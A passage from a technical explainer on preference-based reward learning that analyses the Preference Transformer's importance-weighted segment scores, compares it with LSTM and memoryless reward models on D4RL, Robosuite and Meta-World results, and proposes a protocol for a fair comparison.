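Each row adds up to 1. The column averages are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and these are the importance weights. If the per-step rewards are 1, 2 and 5, the segment score is

$$0.2\times1 + 0.2\times2 + 0.6\times5 = 3.6$$

Going row by row gives the same answer. The three outputs are 3.6, 3.7 and 3.5, and their mean is 3.6. Against a rival segment with a score of 3.0, the preference probability is

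$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3.6-3.0)}} = 0.646$$

and if the person did prefer this segment, the loss is $-\log 0.646 = 0.437$.

Training can reduce this loss in two ways, which the derivatives of the score show:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \hat r_t} = w_t, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial (q_i\cdot k_t)} = \frac{a_{it}\,(\hat r_t - z_i)}{H}$$

The first derivative means that training corrects the rewards most strongly at the steps with the largest weights, whereas with an equal-weight sum it would correct them equally at every step. The second means that training can also change the weights without changing the rewards, shifting weight towards high-reward steps in the preferred segment and low-reward steps in the other.

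The label doesn't determine how much to change the rewards and how much to change the weights. Rewards of 0.6, 1.2 and 9 with equal weights also give a score of 3.6, so they fit this label as well as the original rewards and weights do. The difference would matter for an agent trained on the rewards, because the last step is worth fifteen times as much as the first under these rewards, but only five times as much under the original ones.

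### A weighted average instead of a sum

Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the importance weights do too. The segment score is therefore a weighted average of the per-step rewards and always lies between the smallest and largest of them.

Kim and colleagues present their preference formula as a generalisation of the standard one, which it reduces to when the reward is Markovian and every weight equals 1. Their attention layer cannot give every step a weight of 1; the closest it can get is $1/H$ for each, which gives the mean reward. If all segments have the same length, this hardly matters, since the network can make every reward $H$ times larger, but it does change the scale of the rewards one should expect. With the loop's true rewards and equal weights, the two scores are 0.5 and 0 instead of 3 and 0, and the probability of the correct choice is 0.622 instead of 0.953.

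Segments of different lengths are another matter. Suppose the three-step segment continues for a fourth step with a reward of 2, which gets a weight of 0.2 while the other weights shrink in proportion. The plain sum rises from 8 to 10. The weighted average falls:

$$0.8\times3.6 + 0.2\times2 = 3.28$$

When the score is an average of rewards, a step raises it only if its reward is above the current average, and a long stretch of steady good behaviour is worth no more than a short one. This may be closer to how people judge, since length did not help predict their verdicts in the early film experiment. But averaging is wrong for tasks where the goal is to last, such as staying upright as long as possible. A history-dependent reward could compensate by growing over time, but the model would have to learn this from the labels.

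When scores are averages, the labels also can't determine whether ordinary behaviour should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero, because adding a constant to every reward changes every score by the same amount, whatever the lengths. With an equal-weight sum, labelled pairs of different lengths would give some information about this. The sign of the rewards matters when an episode can end early, because if every step has a negative reward, the agent gets the highest total by ending the episode immediately. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guards against this by setting its memoryless baseline's negative rewards to zero on Hopper and Walker2D, two simulated walking robots whose episodes end when they fall. It leaves rewards unchanged on tasks without early endings.

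Kim and colleagues used only 100-step segments, so they did not test mixed lengths. Anyone who pads shorter segments to fit a batch has to exclude the padding from the softmax and the column average, or the empty steps will receive some of the weight.

### Training and published settings

As in the recurrent model, the preference loss trains the whole network at once, from the token layers to the preference attention layer. The importance weights have no separate training signal.

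The network is small. Kim and colleagues used one set of settings for their experiments on recorded data, and a deeper version for a Hopper robot that learned backflips while the agent was training:

| Setting | Recorded data | Hopper backflip |
|---|---|---|
| Causal transformer layers | 1 | 3 |
| Heads in each causal layer | 4 | 8 |
| Heads in the preference attention layer | 1 | not stated separately |
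| Width of the embeddings | 256 | 256 |
| Segment length | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| Amount of training | 10,000 gradient steps | 100 epochs per round of labels |
| Batch size | 256 pairs | 256 pairs |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Dropout | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On recorded data, the learning rate rises over the first 500 steps and then falls along a cosine curve. The optimiser is AdamW with a weight decay of 0.0001. On a single consumer graphics card from 2018, fitting the reward model to 1,000 labels from a maze task took less than ten minutes, and training the agent afterwards took about an hour.

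With 1,000 labels, training for 10,000 steps at this batch size uses each pair about 2,560 times. A network that can adjust both rewards and weights may overfit with that much repetition, so it makes sense to hold out some pairs and stop training when the loss on them begins to rise. Kim and colleagues say that more layers and gradient steps can improve performance, and that they kept the model small for speed.

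Other researchers have sometimes changed these settings. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* trained a version with three layers and one head, at three times the learning rate. Results for the "Preference Transformer" in later papers may therefore come from a rather different network from the original.

### Relabelling without the importance weights

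To relabel a stored episode, Kim and colleagues give the network the last $H$ steps up to time $t$ and use the final value $\hat r_t$ from the preference attention layer as the reward for step $t$. To make the agent's training more stable, they then rescale the rewards using the maximum episode length and the returns of the best and worst trajectories in the dataset.

The importance weight plays no part in this. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out, since the weight depends on what comes after a step, and the window ends at the step itself. But the loss trained the weighted average, while the agent maximises a (discounted) sum of the unweighted rewards. The two can rank segments differently:

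| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step rewards | 1, 1, 4 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Importance weights | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 |
| Segment score | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Plain sum of rewards | 6 | 7 |

The reward model assigns a probability of 0.646 to A being preferred. If the person chose A, this prediction matches the label, but an agent given the per-step rewards will receive more reward from B.

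To see when this happens, write $\bar r$ for the mean reward in a segment. Because the weights add up to 1, the score splits into two parts:

$$S(\sigma) = \bar r + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(w_t - \frac1H\Big)\big(\hat r_t - \bar r\big)$$

The second part is large when high rewards get high weights. It is 1.4 for segment A and 0.47 for segment B, so it is 0.93 higher for A. The mean reward is only 0.33 higher for B, so A scores higher overall. Without the weights, only the means remain, and B scores higher. For segments of equal length, a reversal therefore needs two segments whose mean rewards are close and whose weights rise with their rewards to very different degrees.

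This follows from arithmetic, and no published experiment seems to have measured how often it happens in a trained Preference Transformer. Kim and colleagues' agents did well on many tasks without the weights, so it can't always be a serious problem. An easy check is to rank the segments in each labelled pair by the segment score and again by the plain sum of the same rewards, then count the disagreements. If the plain sum agrees with held-out labels noticeably less often than the score does, some of what the model learned about people's choices is in the weights and won't reach the agent.

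A simple repair would be to use $H w_t \hat r_t$ as the reward. In the example, the totals would be 10.2 for A and 8.4 for B, which restores the order. But a stored episode is much longer than a segment, so the same step falls into as many as 100 different windows and has a different weight in each. In the window that ends at that step, the weight cannot reflect anything that followed. Averaging a step's weight over all the windows that contain it might work for recorded data. Kim and colleagues list the use of importance weights in reinforcement learning as future work, and suggest using them to choose more informative pairs for people to label and to weight the agent's updates.

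### Teaching Hopper a double backflip

Memory seems most obviously useful in the backflip experiment. The aim was for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to turn over twice in each jump. The benchmark did not include a reward formula for this, and Kim and colleagues argue that such a reward must account for how many rotations the robot has already made.

The agent learned online, so its behaviour kept supplying new segments. For the first 10,000 timesteps it explored under an intrinsic reward, which encourages varied behaviour without human input. The researchers then labelled 100 pairs, trained the reward model, and used it to relabel all the agent's past experience. They repeated this every 10,000 timesteps. Three rounds, or 300 labels, were enough for double backflips, and the researchers also show a triple backflip on video.

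An agent with a memoryless reward model did not learn the double backflip. According to the project page of Kim and colleagues, the memoryless model and the Preference Transformer were trained on the same 300 labels, and the memoryless agent struggled to land. That failure is slightly different from losing count of the flips. Good landings might depend on history too, but the weaker agent may just have had a less well-shaped reward. And if the simulator reports the torso's angle without resetting it after a full turn, the state already contains much of the information a memoryless model would need to count the flips.

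The evidence consists of videos, with no success rates over repeated runs. If the 300 shared pairs all came from the agent with the Preference Transformer, the memoryless model was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn from another agent's behaviour. The result is good evidence that the architecture can be trained online with few labels, but weaker evidence that memory was the reason it succeeded. Without an LSTM in the comparison, the result can't show that the memory had to be a transformer.

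### Later changes to the attention layer

Several later models replace the preference attention layer. *PrefMMT*, which also learns from people's pairwise choices, processes states and actions in separate three-layer causal transformers. Cross-attention then applies queries from the states to keys and values from the actions, and queries from the actions to keys and values from the states. The model averages the two results to get one reward per timestep, then sums these rewards to score the segment.

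*PrefMMT* describes the rewards as implicitly weighted because attention helped to compute them, but it scores a segment by adding them with equal weight. The loss therefore uses the same total reward that the agent receives, so the reversal in the example cannot occur within a labelled segment. Its average maze score was well above the Preference Transformer's, but fell slightly below it when the researchers removed either the separate transformers or the cross-attention. They didn't test a version with the importance weights put back, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropping them helped.

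*Zero-shot Preference Learning for Offline RL via Optimal Transport* (2023) transfers preference labels from one task to another instead of collecting new ones from people. Some of the transferred labels are wrong, so its Robust Preference Transformer changes the layer to have one branch for the mean of each reward and another for the variance, which represents uncertainty about the reward.

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but takes the weights from somewhere other than the labels. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use an expert's demonstration of the task. For each step in a labelled segment they find the most similar step in the demonstration, at distance $d_t$, and compute

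$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{H} e^{-d_l/\tau}}$$

A small temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the most expert-like steps, and a very large $\tau$ makes all the weights equal. Of the values tried, 0.7 worked best. The per-step rewards come from a memoryless network. With 200 human labels and one demonstration, the resulting agents closed a box in 56.4% of attempts, compared with 19.2% for the Preference Transformer, which had no demonstration.

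Both the rewards and the distances depend only on single steps, however, so the two loop segments would still get equal scores.

### Using weights in the agent's reward

A few methods do pass attention weights on to the agent. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) trains a separate transformer to predict the next state and averages its attention weights over the layers to get an importance for each step. It then spreads the segment's predicted return over the steps in proportion to their importance and trains the reward model towards these targets. The rewards used for relabelling therefore already reflect the attention weights. However, a step that helps predict the next state may not matter to the person giving preferences.

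Gao and colleagues tried the same kind of redistribution with their demonstration-based weights, and it did worse than their weighted sum on all three tasks they tested. On a sweeping task with 200 labels, the success rate was 36.8% with redistribution and 74.8% with the weighted sum. They suspect that the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss, which seems plausible, since rewards held to fixed proportions may not fit the choices well. Putting the weights into the rewards therefore does not always help, even when the weights are informative.

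Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, come closest to the $w_t\hat r_t$ repair. Their transformer learns to predict an episode's return instead of a preference. To compute one step's reward, they set every other entry in the last row of the attention matrix to zero and run the rest of the calculation as usual, so the reward depends on both the attention weight and the value. They considered setting the remaining entry to 1, which would drop the weight, but rejected it because the network encodes part of its prediction in the attention, making the values alone unreliable as per-step rewards.

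This is the same concern as in the reversal example, although their model is trained on returns. They don't guarantee that the rewards add up to any particular quantity, and they say the practical results are the only justification. Their method also stores each reward under its state-action pair, and the agent looks up the nearest stored pair. In the loop example, waiting in the treasure zone would have the same entry with or without the key, so the lookup would lose the history the transformer had used.

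For language models, *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a reward model's attention weights to spread its final reward over the words of an answer. This is a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. In *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024) use attention within a sequence to model delayed rewards that are not plain sums. Their method is close to the weighted score of Kim and colleagues, but it again learns from numerical rewards.

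### Using the segment score itself

A reward model can also score a whole window of steps instead of each step separately. *PrefO2O* (2026) encodes the last $H$ steps as a single vector, computes one score from it, and gives the agent that score as the reward for the current step. The window is as long as the training segments, so the model always gets the kind of input it was trained on.

The same rule would be easy to apply to a Preference Transformer, and the importance weights would then affect the reward. The drawback is that a single good moment stays in the window for up to 100 steps and can raise the reward at each of them, even when the agent is doing nothing useful.

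Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, go further and change how the policy learns. They object in general to training a model on whole segments and then using it on single steps, because many different per-step values fit the same labels, even when the score is an equal-weight sum. Their model estimates advantages (how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average) and adds them up to a segment total $A(\sigma)$. The policy $\pi$ then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with every action in a segment weighted by that total:

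$$\sum_{\sigma}\ \sum_{(s_t,a_t)\in\sigma} e^{A(\sigma)/\lambda}\,\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

A smaller $\lambda$ concentrates learning on the highest-scoring segments. Replacing $A(\sigma)$ with the Preference Transformer's score would let the agent learn from the quantity that was fitted to the labels, and no weights would be lost. But every action in a segment would then get the same credit. A clumsy step in an otherwise good segment would count as much as the step that made it good, and the policy could learn to tell them apart only if the clumsy step also appeared in worse segments.

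## Comparing the two fairly: published results and what they isolate

The most direct comparison of an LSTM and a transformer as reward models comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained both on the same human choices. Agents trained with the Preference Transformer did better on average, and the difference was large in the maze tasks. But the two reward models differed in how they scored a segment as well as in their memory, and later experiments suggest that the memoryless baseline, at least, was poorly tuned. The results are therefore good evidence that the Preference Transformer beat this particular LSTM, but much weaker evidence that attention is a better memory than recurrence.

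### Tasks and labels

Kim and colleagues used twelve sets of recorded episodes from two public benchmarks, D4RL and Robomimic. The tasks fall into three groups:

- In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a medium or large maze to a goal. The "play" episodes have hand-picked goals, and the "diverse" episodes have random starts and goals. The task's own reward is zero except close to the goal.
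- The locomotion tasks use Hopper and Walker2D, whose own rewards favour moving forward, staying upright and saving energy. The "medium-replay" episodes are the stored experience of a partly trained agent. The "medium-expert" episodes are an equal mix of expert and partly trained behaviour.
- In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a drink can to a bin. People recorded the episodes by steering the arm remotely, either one skilled operator or six operators of varying skill.

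The researchers themselves labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per dataset, with each clip lasting about three seconds. Their written instructions for AntMaze were to mark down a robot that had fallen over or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. For Hopper, an unsteady landing counted against a clip even if the robot covered more ground. The labellers knew the tasks well, so the labels are probably cleaner than most projects could expect, but they reflect the judgement of only a few people.

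For comparison, a scripted teacher also labelled pairs, always preferring the segment with the higher total task reward.

### How the agent learns from the rewards

After relabelling, every agent learned through Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an algorithm that works from recorded episodes and never tries out actions of its own during training. It fits three networks. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ estimates how good the state is if the agent picks one of the better recorded actions, and $\pi$ is the policy. With a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, the first two minimise

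$$\big(\hat r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\kappa - \mathbf 1[Q<V]\big|\,\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)^2$$

and the policy maximises

$$e^{\beta\,(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t))}\,\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1[Q<V]$ is 1 when $Q$ is below $V$ and 0 otherwise. For the Robosuite tasks, *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) lists $\kappa=0.7$ and $\beta=0.5$. Suppose two actions are equally common in some state and have $Q$ values of 0 and 10. Ordinary squared error would give $V=5$, but the loss used here gives $V=7$ because it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The policy then imitates the better action with weight $e^{1.5}=4.48$ and the worse one with weight $e^{-3.5}=0.03$.

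The agent only imitates recorded actions, so if most of the recorded behaviour is good, even a poor reward model may produce a decent agent. None of the three networks receives any history, and Hejna and Sadigh call the combination of a history-dependent reward and a memoryless agent theoretically inconsistent. In practice, if the same state and action get different rewards after different histories, the squared error pulls $Q$ towards their average. In the loop example, waiting in the treasure zone would get a value between its values with and without the key. Some of the information about history in either model's rewards is therefore lost before it can influence the agent.

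### The scores

Kim and colleagues trained each reward model and agent eight times. AntMaze and locomotion scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an expert gets 100, while Robosuite scores are success rates in per cent. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the eight runs.

| Dataset | LSTM, human labels | Transformer, human labels | LSTM, scripted teacher | Transformer, scripted teacher |
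|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium-play | 62.88 ± 5.99 | 70.13 ± 3.76 | 66.13 ± 3.36 | 66.13 ± 3.36 |
| AntMaze medium-diverse | 20.13 ± 17.12 | 65.25 ± 3.59 | 67.00 ± 5.90 | 68.13 ± 4.88 |
| AntMaze large-play | 14.13 ± 3.60 | 42.38 ± 9.98 | 10.75 ± 1.98 | 23.13 ± 13.10 |
| AntMaze large-diverse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 19.63 ± 3.70 | 12.00 ± 3.59 | 44.50 ± 5.90 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 57.88 ± 40.63 | 84.54 ± 4.07 | 72.33 ± 0.01 | 94.19 ± 6.08 |
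| Hopper medium-expert | 38.63 ± 35.58 | 68.96 ± 33.86 | 85.97 ± 37.91 | 39.14 ± 29.33 |
| Walker2D medium-replay | 77.00 ± 3.03 | 71.27 ± 10.30 | 73.63 ± 7.35 | 77.08 ± 9.84 |
| Walker2D medium-expert | 110.39 ± 0.93 | 110.13 ± 0.21 | 110.41 ± 0.82 | 109.99 ± 0.63 |
| Lift, one operator | 91.50 ± 5.42 | 91.75 ± 5.90 | 80.00 ± 19.18 | 92.50 ± 4.24 |
| Lift, six operators | 90.75 ± 5.75 | 86.75 ± 5.95 | 91.50 ± 5.42 | 93.00 ± 3.55 |
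| Can, one operator | 62.00 ± 10.90 | 69.67 ± 5.89 | 67.75 ± 6.80 | 69.75 ± 9.04 |
| Can, six operators | 30.50 ± 8.73 | 50.50 ± 6.48 | 54.25 ± 5.57 | 55.25 ± 6.65 |

With human labels, the transformer leads on nine of the twelve datasets. The table below shows the group averages. Its last column gives the transformer's lead over the LSTM, with a rough standard error calculated from the published deviations, assuming independent runs.

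| Tasks and labels | Memoryless | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 25.1 ± 1.9 |
| AntMaze, scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 11.0 ± 1.5 |
| Locomotion, human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 12.7 ± 5.7 |
| Locomotion, scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | -5.5 ± 4.4 |
| Robosuite, human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 6.0 ± 1.8 |
| Robosuite, scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 4.3 ± 2.2 |

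Agents trained on the true task reward averaged 58.79 on AntMaze, 84.37 on locomotion and 78.56 on Robosuite.

The transformer's lead on AntMaze is far too large to come from random variation between training runs. Its locomotion lead is less certain, since all of it comes from Hopper, where the LSTM's results varied widely between runs. With the scripted teacher, the LSTM is ahead on locomotion, but only because of Hopper medium-expert. Even agents trained with the true reward had a standard deviation of 41.47 on that dataset, so the reward models don't cause all of the noise. Most of the transformer's Robosuite lead with human labels comes from one dataset, the can task with six operators.

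All eight runs used the same labelled pairs, so these standard errors reflect the randomness of training but not how much the results would change with a different sample of pairs. With only 100 labels on some datasets, they could change a good deal.

Two of the scripted-teacher entries look odd. For AntMaze medium-play, the LSTM and the transformer have identical means and deviations, probably because of a copying error. The transformer's entry is more likely to be wrong, because its printed group average would require a medium-play score of about 64.2, while the LSTM's average agrees with its four entries. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion. The LSTM's deviation of 0.01 on Hopper medium-replay is also hard to believe, since the other Hopper deviations range from 4 to 41.

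Kim and colleagues added a human evaluation on the four AntMaze tasks. They compared anonymised episodes from agents trained with different reward models, over 40 sets of comparisons, and preferred the transformer's agents to both the LSTM's and the memoryless model's. This partly addresses the concern that the benchmark score measures the original task reward and not what the labellers wanted. But the judges had designed the method, they skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally, and they judged only the tasks on which the scores already differed most.

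The ranking also held when the agents received the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input. The transformer led on all eight datasets tested, averaging 37.79 against 19.96 on AntMaze and 76.91 against 51.92 on locomotion. Its lead therefore does not depend on the agent having no history at all, although one past reward provides very little.

### Two changes at once

The Preference Transformer scores a segment with importance weights, while the LSTM in the same experiment used an equal-weight sum. Two architectures and two scoring rules give four possible models, and Kim and colleagues tested only these two. The entries are their averages with human labels for AntMaze, locomotion and Robosuite, in that order.

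| | Equal-weight sum | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 24.29, 70.98, 68.69 | missing |
| Transformer | missing | 49.35, 83.72, 74.66 |

Write $L$ and $T$ for the scores of the LSTM and the transformer, with a subscript for the scoring rule. The published lead is the sum of two unknown parts:

$$T_{\text{weights}} - L_{\text{equal}} = \underbrace{(T_{\text{equal}} - L_{\text{equal}})}_{\text{changing the architecture}} + \underbrace{(T_{\text{weights}} - T_{\text{equal}})}_{\text{changing the scoring rule}}$$

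On AntMaze the total difference is 25.06 points. If a transformer with an equal-weight sum scored 45, the architecture would account for 20.71 points and the weights for 4.35. If it scored 30, the split would be 5.71 and 19.35. The published results are consistent with either split. Testing only this combination would still not fully separate the two effects, because importance weights might help an LSTM more or less than they help a transformer.

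Neither missing model is hard to build. The preference attention layer takes one vector per timestep from any source, so it can be applied to an LSTM's hidden states. The missing transformer model would keep the per-step rewards and weight them equally. *PrefMMT* adds its transformer's rewards with equal weight, but it also rearranges the attention layers, so it can't substitute for the missing transformer model.

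The scripted-teacher results give some indirect evidence on whether importance weights help to fit human choices. The scripted teacher compares equal-weight sums, so the LSTM's scoring rule is correct for scripted labels but may be wrong for human ones. The transformer's lead is larger with human labels in all three groups, rising from 11.0 to 25.1 points on AntMaze. This could be because importance weights help to fit human choices, or because the LSTM is worse at learning from inconsistent labels.

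However, the transformer still led on AntMaze with the scripted teacher, whose labels need neither weights nor memory. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history lets the transformer produce a better-shaped reward, one that guides the agent more helpfully toward the goal. That may be right, but other factors, such as the size of the network or how well its training settings suited the task, could also explain the lead.

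The networks differed in size. Hejna and Sadigh count the parameters of each whole method, reward model and agent together. Their own method has no reward model, so subtracting its total from the others leaves 69,889 parameters for the memoryless reward model, 230,209 for the LSTM and 2,663,681 for the transformer. The transformer figure seems high for a single layer of width 256, whose attention and feed-forward matrices would normally have about 0.8 million entries, so the count may be for a deeper version. Even a single layer would have more than three times as many parameters as the LSTM.

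It is also unclear how much effort went into tuning the LSTM. Kim and colleagues list the transformer's training settings in full and give a learning rate for the memoryless model, but for the LSTM they describe only the architecture, which Early and colleagues had designed for predicting returns.

### What tuning did for the memoryless baseline

The best evidence that tuning matters comes from the memoryless model. Hejna and Sadigh propose learning $Q$ directly from preference labels, without a separate reward model. For comparison, they retrained the memoryless reward model on the human labels of Kim and colleagues. The agents used IQL as before.

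| Reward model | Locomotion | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, Kim and colleagues | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Memoryless, Hejna and Sadigh | 87.8 | 79.7 |
| LSTM, Kim and colleagues | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer, Kim and colleagues | 83.7 | 74.7 |

Both memoryless networks had two layers of 256 units and the same learning rate, so a better architecture cannot explain the gain. Hejna and Sadigh attribute it to careful tuning and to training on random crops of the segments, typically 64 steps out of 100. They also found that agents on a different benchmark did worse when the reward model was trained for too few or too many steps.

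On locomotion, retraining the memoryless model added 25 points, twice the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Retraining the LSTM might have closed that lead, or the transformer might have improved just as much with retraining. Hejna and Sadigh copied the LSTM and transformer scores from the earlier paper without retraining either model. Their averages come from five runs instead of eight, and one of the retrained model's Hopper scores had a standard deviation of 35. They also left out AntMaze, where the transformer's lead is largest.

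Hejna and Sadigh consider random crops unsuitable for history-dependent models, presumably because a crop can cut off the event that explains the label. Cropping hurts a memoryless model much less, so allowing it in a comparison gives that model an advantage that has nothing to do with memory.

### Whether the transformer's advantage recurs

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) included AntMaze in a larger benchmark, *Uni-RLHF*. They collected preference labels from about 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, gave them examples with explanations, and discarded work that agreed too rarely with expert labels. They then compared a memoryless reward model with a transformer based on the Preference Transformer, including its importance weights, over three runs each, but did not test an LSTM.

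On the four mazes that Kim and colleagues used, IQL agents averaged 51.7 with the memoryless model and 51.1 with the transformer. The transformer's score is close to its earlier 49.35, but the memoryless model's is far above its earlier 20.16. The labels and the IQL implementation differed, so the reason for the improvement is uncertain. Still, the result shows that agents can average about 50 on these mazes with a reward model that has no memory.

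This also bears on the LSTM, even though nobody ran one here. An LSTM with a skip connection can ignore its hidden state and behave like a memoryless model, so a well-trained one should be able to reach a similar score. Its average of 24.29 therefore looks more like a training problem than a limit of recurrent memory. Most of the AntMaze labelling instructions support this reading, because a robot's current position and velocity usually show whether it has fallen or is heading away from the goal. Whether it has been wandering is harder to tell from one step.

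The result depends on the agent's learning algorithm. Yuan and colleagues also used CQL and TD3BC, two other algorithms for recorded data, and with crowdsourced labels the transformer had the higher average in eight of nine combinations of algorithm and task group. It was behind only with IQL on locomotion, the combination closest to the earlier experiment. They conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average, especially where the task reward is sparse. With scripted labels, however, it was ahead in four of the nine combinations.

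Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, reran both models on the same locomotion data with five runs each, again without an LSTM. Their averages over nine datasets can be set beside the original ones:

| Agent algorithm | Memoryless, Yuan and colleagues | Transformer, Yuan and colleagues | Memoryless, Pang and colleagues | Transformer, Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.29 | 69.09 | 72.71 | 71.49 |
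| CQL | 50.14 | 55.65 | 52.40 | 57.01 |
| TD3BC | 51.86 | 71.76 | 45.87 | 51.77 |

In the repeat, the transformer's 20-point lead with TD3BC shrank to six points. Scores on individual datasets changed much more, even though the model, data and labels were supposed to be the same. The transformer's score went from 99.42 to 22.35 with TD3BC on Hopper medium, and from 22.65 to 88.77 with IQL on Hopper medium-replay. When a repeat can differ by more than 60 points in either direction, a lead of a few points on such datasets means very little. The same caution applies to the LSTM comparison.

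Pang and colleagues were mainly testing their own reward model, which adapts a diffusion network (a design best known for generating images) to judge single state-action pairs. With IQL, the better version of this model averaged 79.27 on the nine datasets. It beat the transformer on locomotion despite having no memory, which is further reason to doubt that memory helps much on these tasks.

Results on a different set of tasks give the clearest sign that the two architectures have strengths and weaknesses. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compared the Preference Transformer with a memoryless model on eight robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using a scripted teacher to label preferences, IQL to train the policies, and six runs. With 500 labels, the average success rate was 40.9% for the transformer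 and 40.4% for the memoryless model. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 38.7% and 43.8%.

Those averages combine very different results across tasks. With 500 labels, the transformer scored 82.40% against 50.53% at pulling a lever, but 43.07% against 79.80% at sweeping. It led on the same four tasks at both label counts, so the pattern is probably not just noise. Since the scripted teacher's labels depend only on summed task rewards, a need for memory does not obviously explain the transformer's successes, and this comparison did not include an LSTM either.

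Choi and colleagues also show how much a scoring rule can matter by itself. They replaced the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with the scores themselves, keeping the scores positive:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{S(\sigma^1)}{S(\sigma^1)+S(\sigma^0)}$$

On four tasks with 500 labels, this raised the memoryless model's average success rate from 30.2% to 48.9%. The change differs from adding importance weights, so the result doesn't fill either missing cell. But the improvement makes it quite plausible that a large part of the Preference Transformer's lead over the LSTM comes from the scoring rule.

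### A protocol for a fair test

Even a carefully matched comparison could fail to separate the reward models if the benchmark is poorly chosen. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin et al. (2023) found that a trivial reward function produces good agents in many tasks with recorded data. Choi and colleagues avoided D4RL for this reason, citing earlier findings that agents can do well there with zero, random or reversed rewards. On Walker2D medium-expert, the agents that Kim and colleagues trained without the extra history input averaged between 107 and 111 whichever reward they learned from, so the dataset is of little use for comparing reward models in that setting.

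A fair test would therefore look something like this:

1. **Choose tasks on which the reward matters.** Train one agent on the true reward and another on a reward of zero everywhere, which reduces IQL to plain imitation of the data. Leave out any dataset on which the two score about the same. At least one task should have a scripted teacher with a known history-dependent rule, like the key and the treasure, and on that task every agent should have the same kind of memory of its own.
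2. **Fill in the whole table.** Train the LSTM and the transformer with both scoring rules, using the same preference attention layer for both. It is worth adding a memoryless model with each rule, to see what importance weights contribute when there is no memory.
3. **Put the scores on the same scale.** Use the mean reward as the equal-weight score. Importance weights add up to 1, so a plain sum over 100 steps would give much larger scores and larger corrections to each reward.
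4. **Match the sizes.** Compare the models at two or more parameter counts, for example 230,000 and 2.7 million, in case one architecture needs more parameters than the other to work well.
5. **Match the tuning.** Give each model the same number of trial settings and choose among them by the loss on a validation set of labelled pairs. Choosing by agent score would use the true reward, which a real project does not have. Use cropping for all of the models or for none.
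6. **Use the same labels, more than once.** All models should train on the same pairs, and the whole experiment should be repeated with several different samples of pairs, so that the spread includes the luck of the labelling.
7. **Relabel in the same way.** Kim and colleagues describe a window of the last 100 steps for the transformer but don't say whether the LSTM used one. Both should read the same window, and both sets of rewards should go through the same rescaling. A separate run can let the LSTM read whole episodes.
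8. **Report held-out preference accuracy beside the agent's score.** This is the share of untied test pairs, used for neither training nor tuning, in which the model gives the preferred segment the higher score. For models with importance weights, it should also be calculated from the plain sum of per-step rewards, since those are what the agent receives.

It is worth calculating beforehand how many runs a comparison needs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 35 points, as on Hopper medium-expert, eight runs per model give a standard error of 17.5 points for the difference between two models. Reducing that to 5 points would take 98 runs of each. Measuring accuracy takes much less computation because it doesn't require training an agent, although with 100 test pairs, an accuracy of 80% would still have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

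Reporting both prediction accuracy and agent performance would also help show where a difference between the models arises. If the transformer predicted held-out choices better but agents trained on its rewards did no better, either the per-step rewards had lost information that the segment scores contained, or the agents could not use it. If the two models predicted choices equally well but their agents still performed differently, the cause would more likely be how each model spreads reward over the steps of a segment, which the labels only loosely determine.

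## Handling long segments and whole episodes

Length causes two separate problems for a reward model. Within a training segment, the model may fail to retain information about an early event until the step where it matters. The model must also assign rewards beyond the length it trained on, because most stored episodes are longer than any training segment. Episodes for the simulated walking robots run for up to 1,000 steps, while people have usually labelled clips of 100 or 200. A model can handle one problem well and the other badly. For example, a model trained on 100-step segments may retain all the relevant information within them but still assign a poor reward at step 101.

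### How a recurrent memory fades

An LSTM multiplies its cell memory by the forget gate at every step. If the gate stays at $f$ and the network writes nothing new, the memory left after $k$ steps is

$$c_{t+k} = f^{k}\,c_t$$

| Forget gate | Steps until half is left | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.6% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
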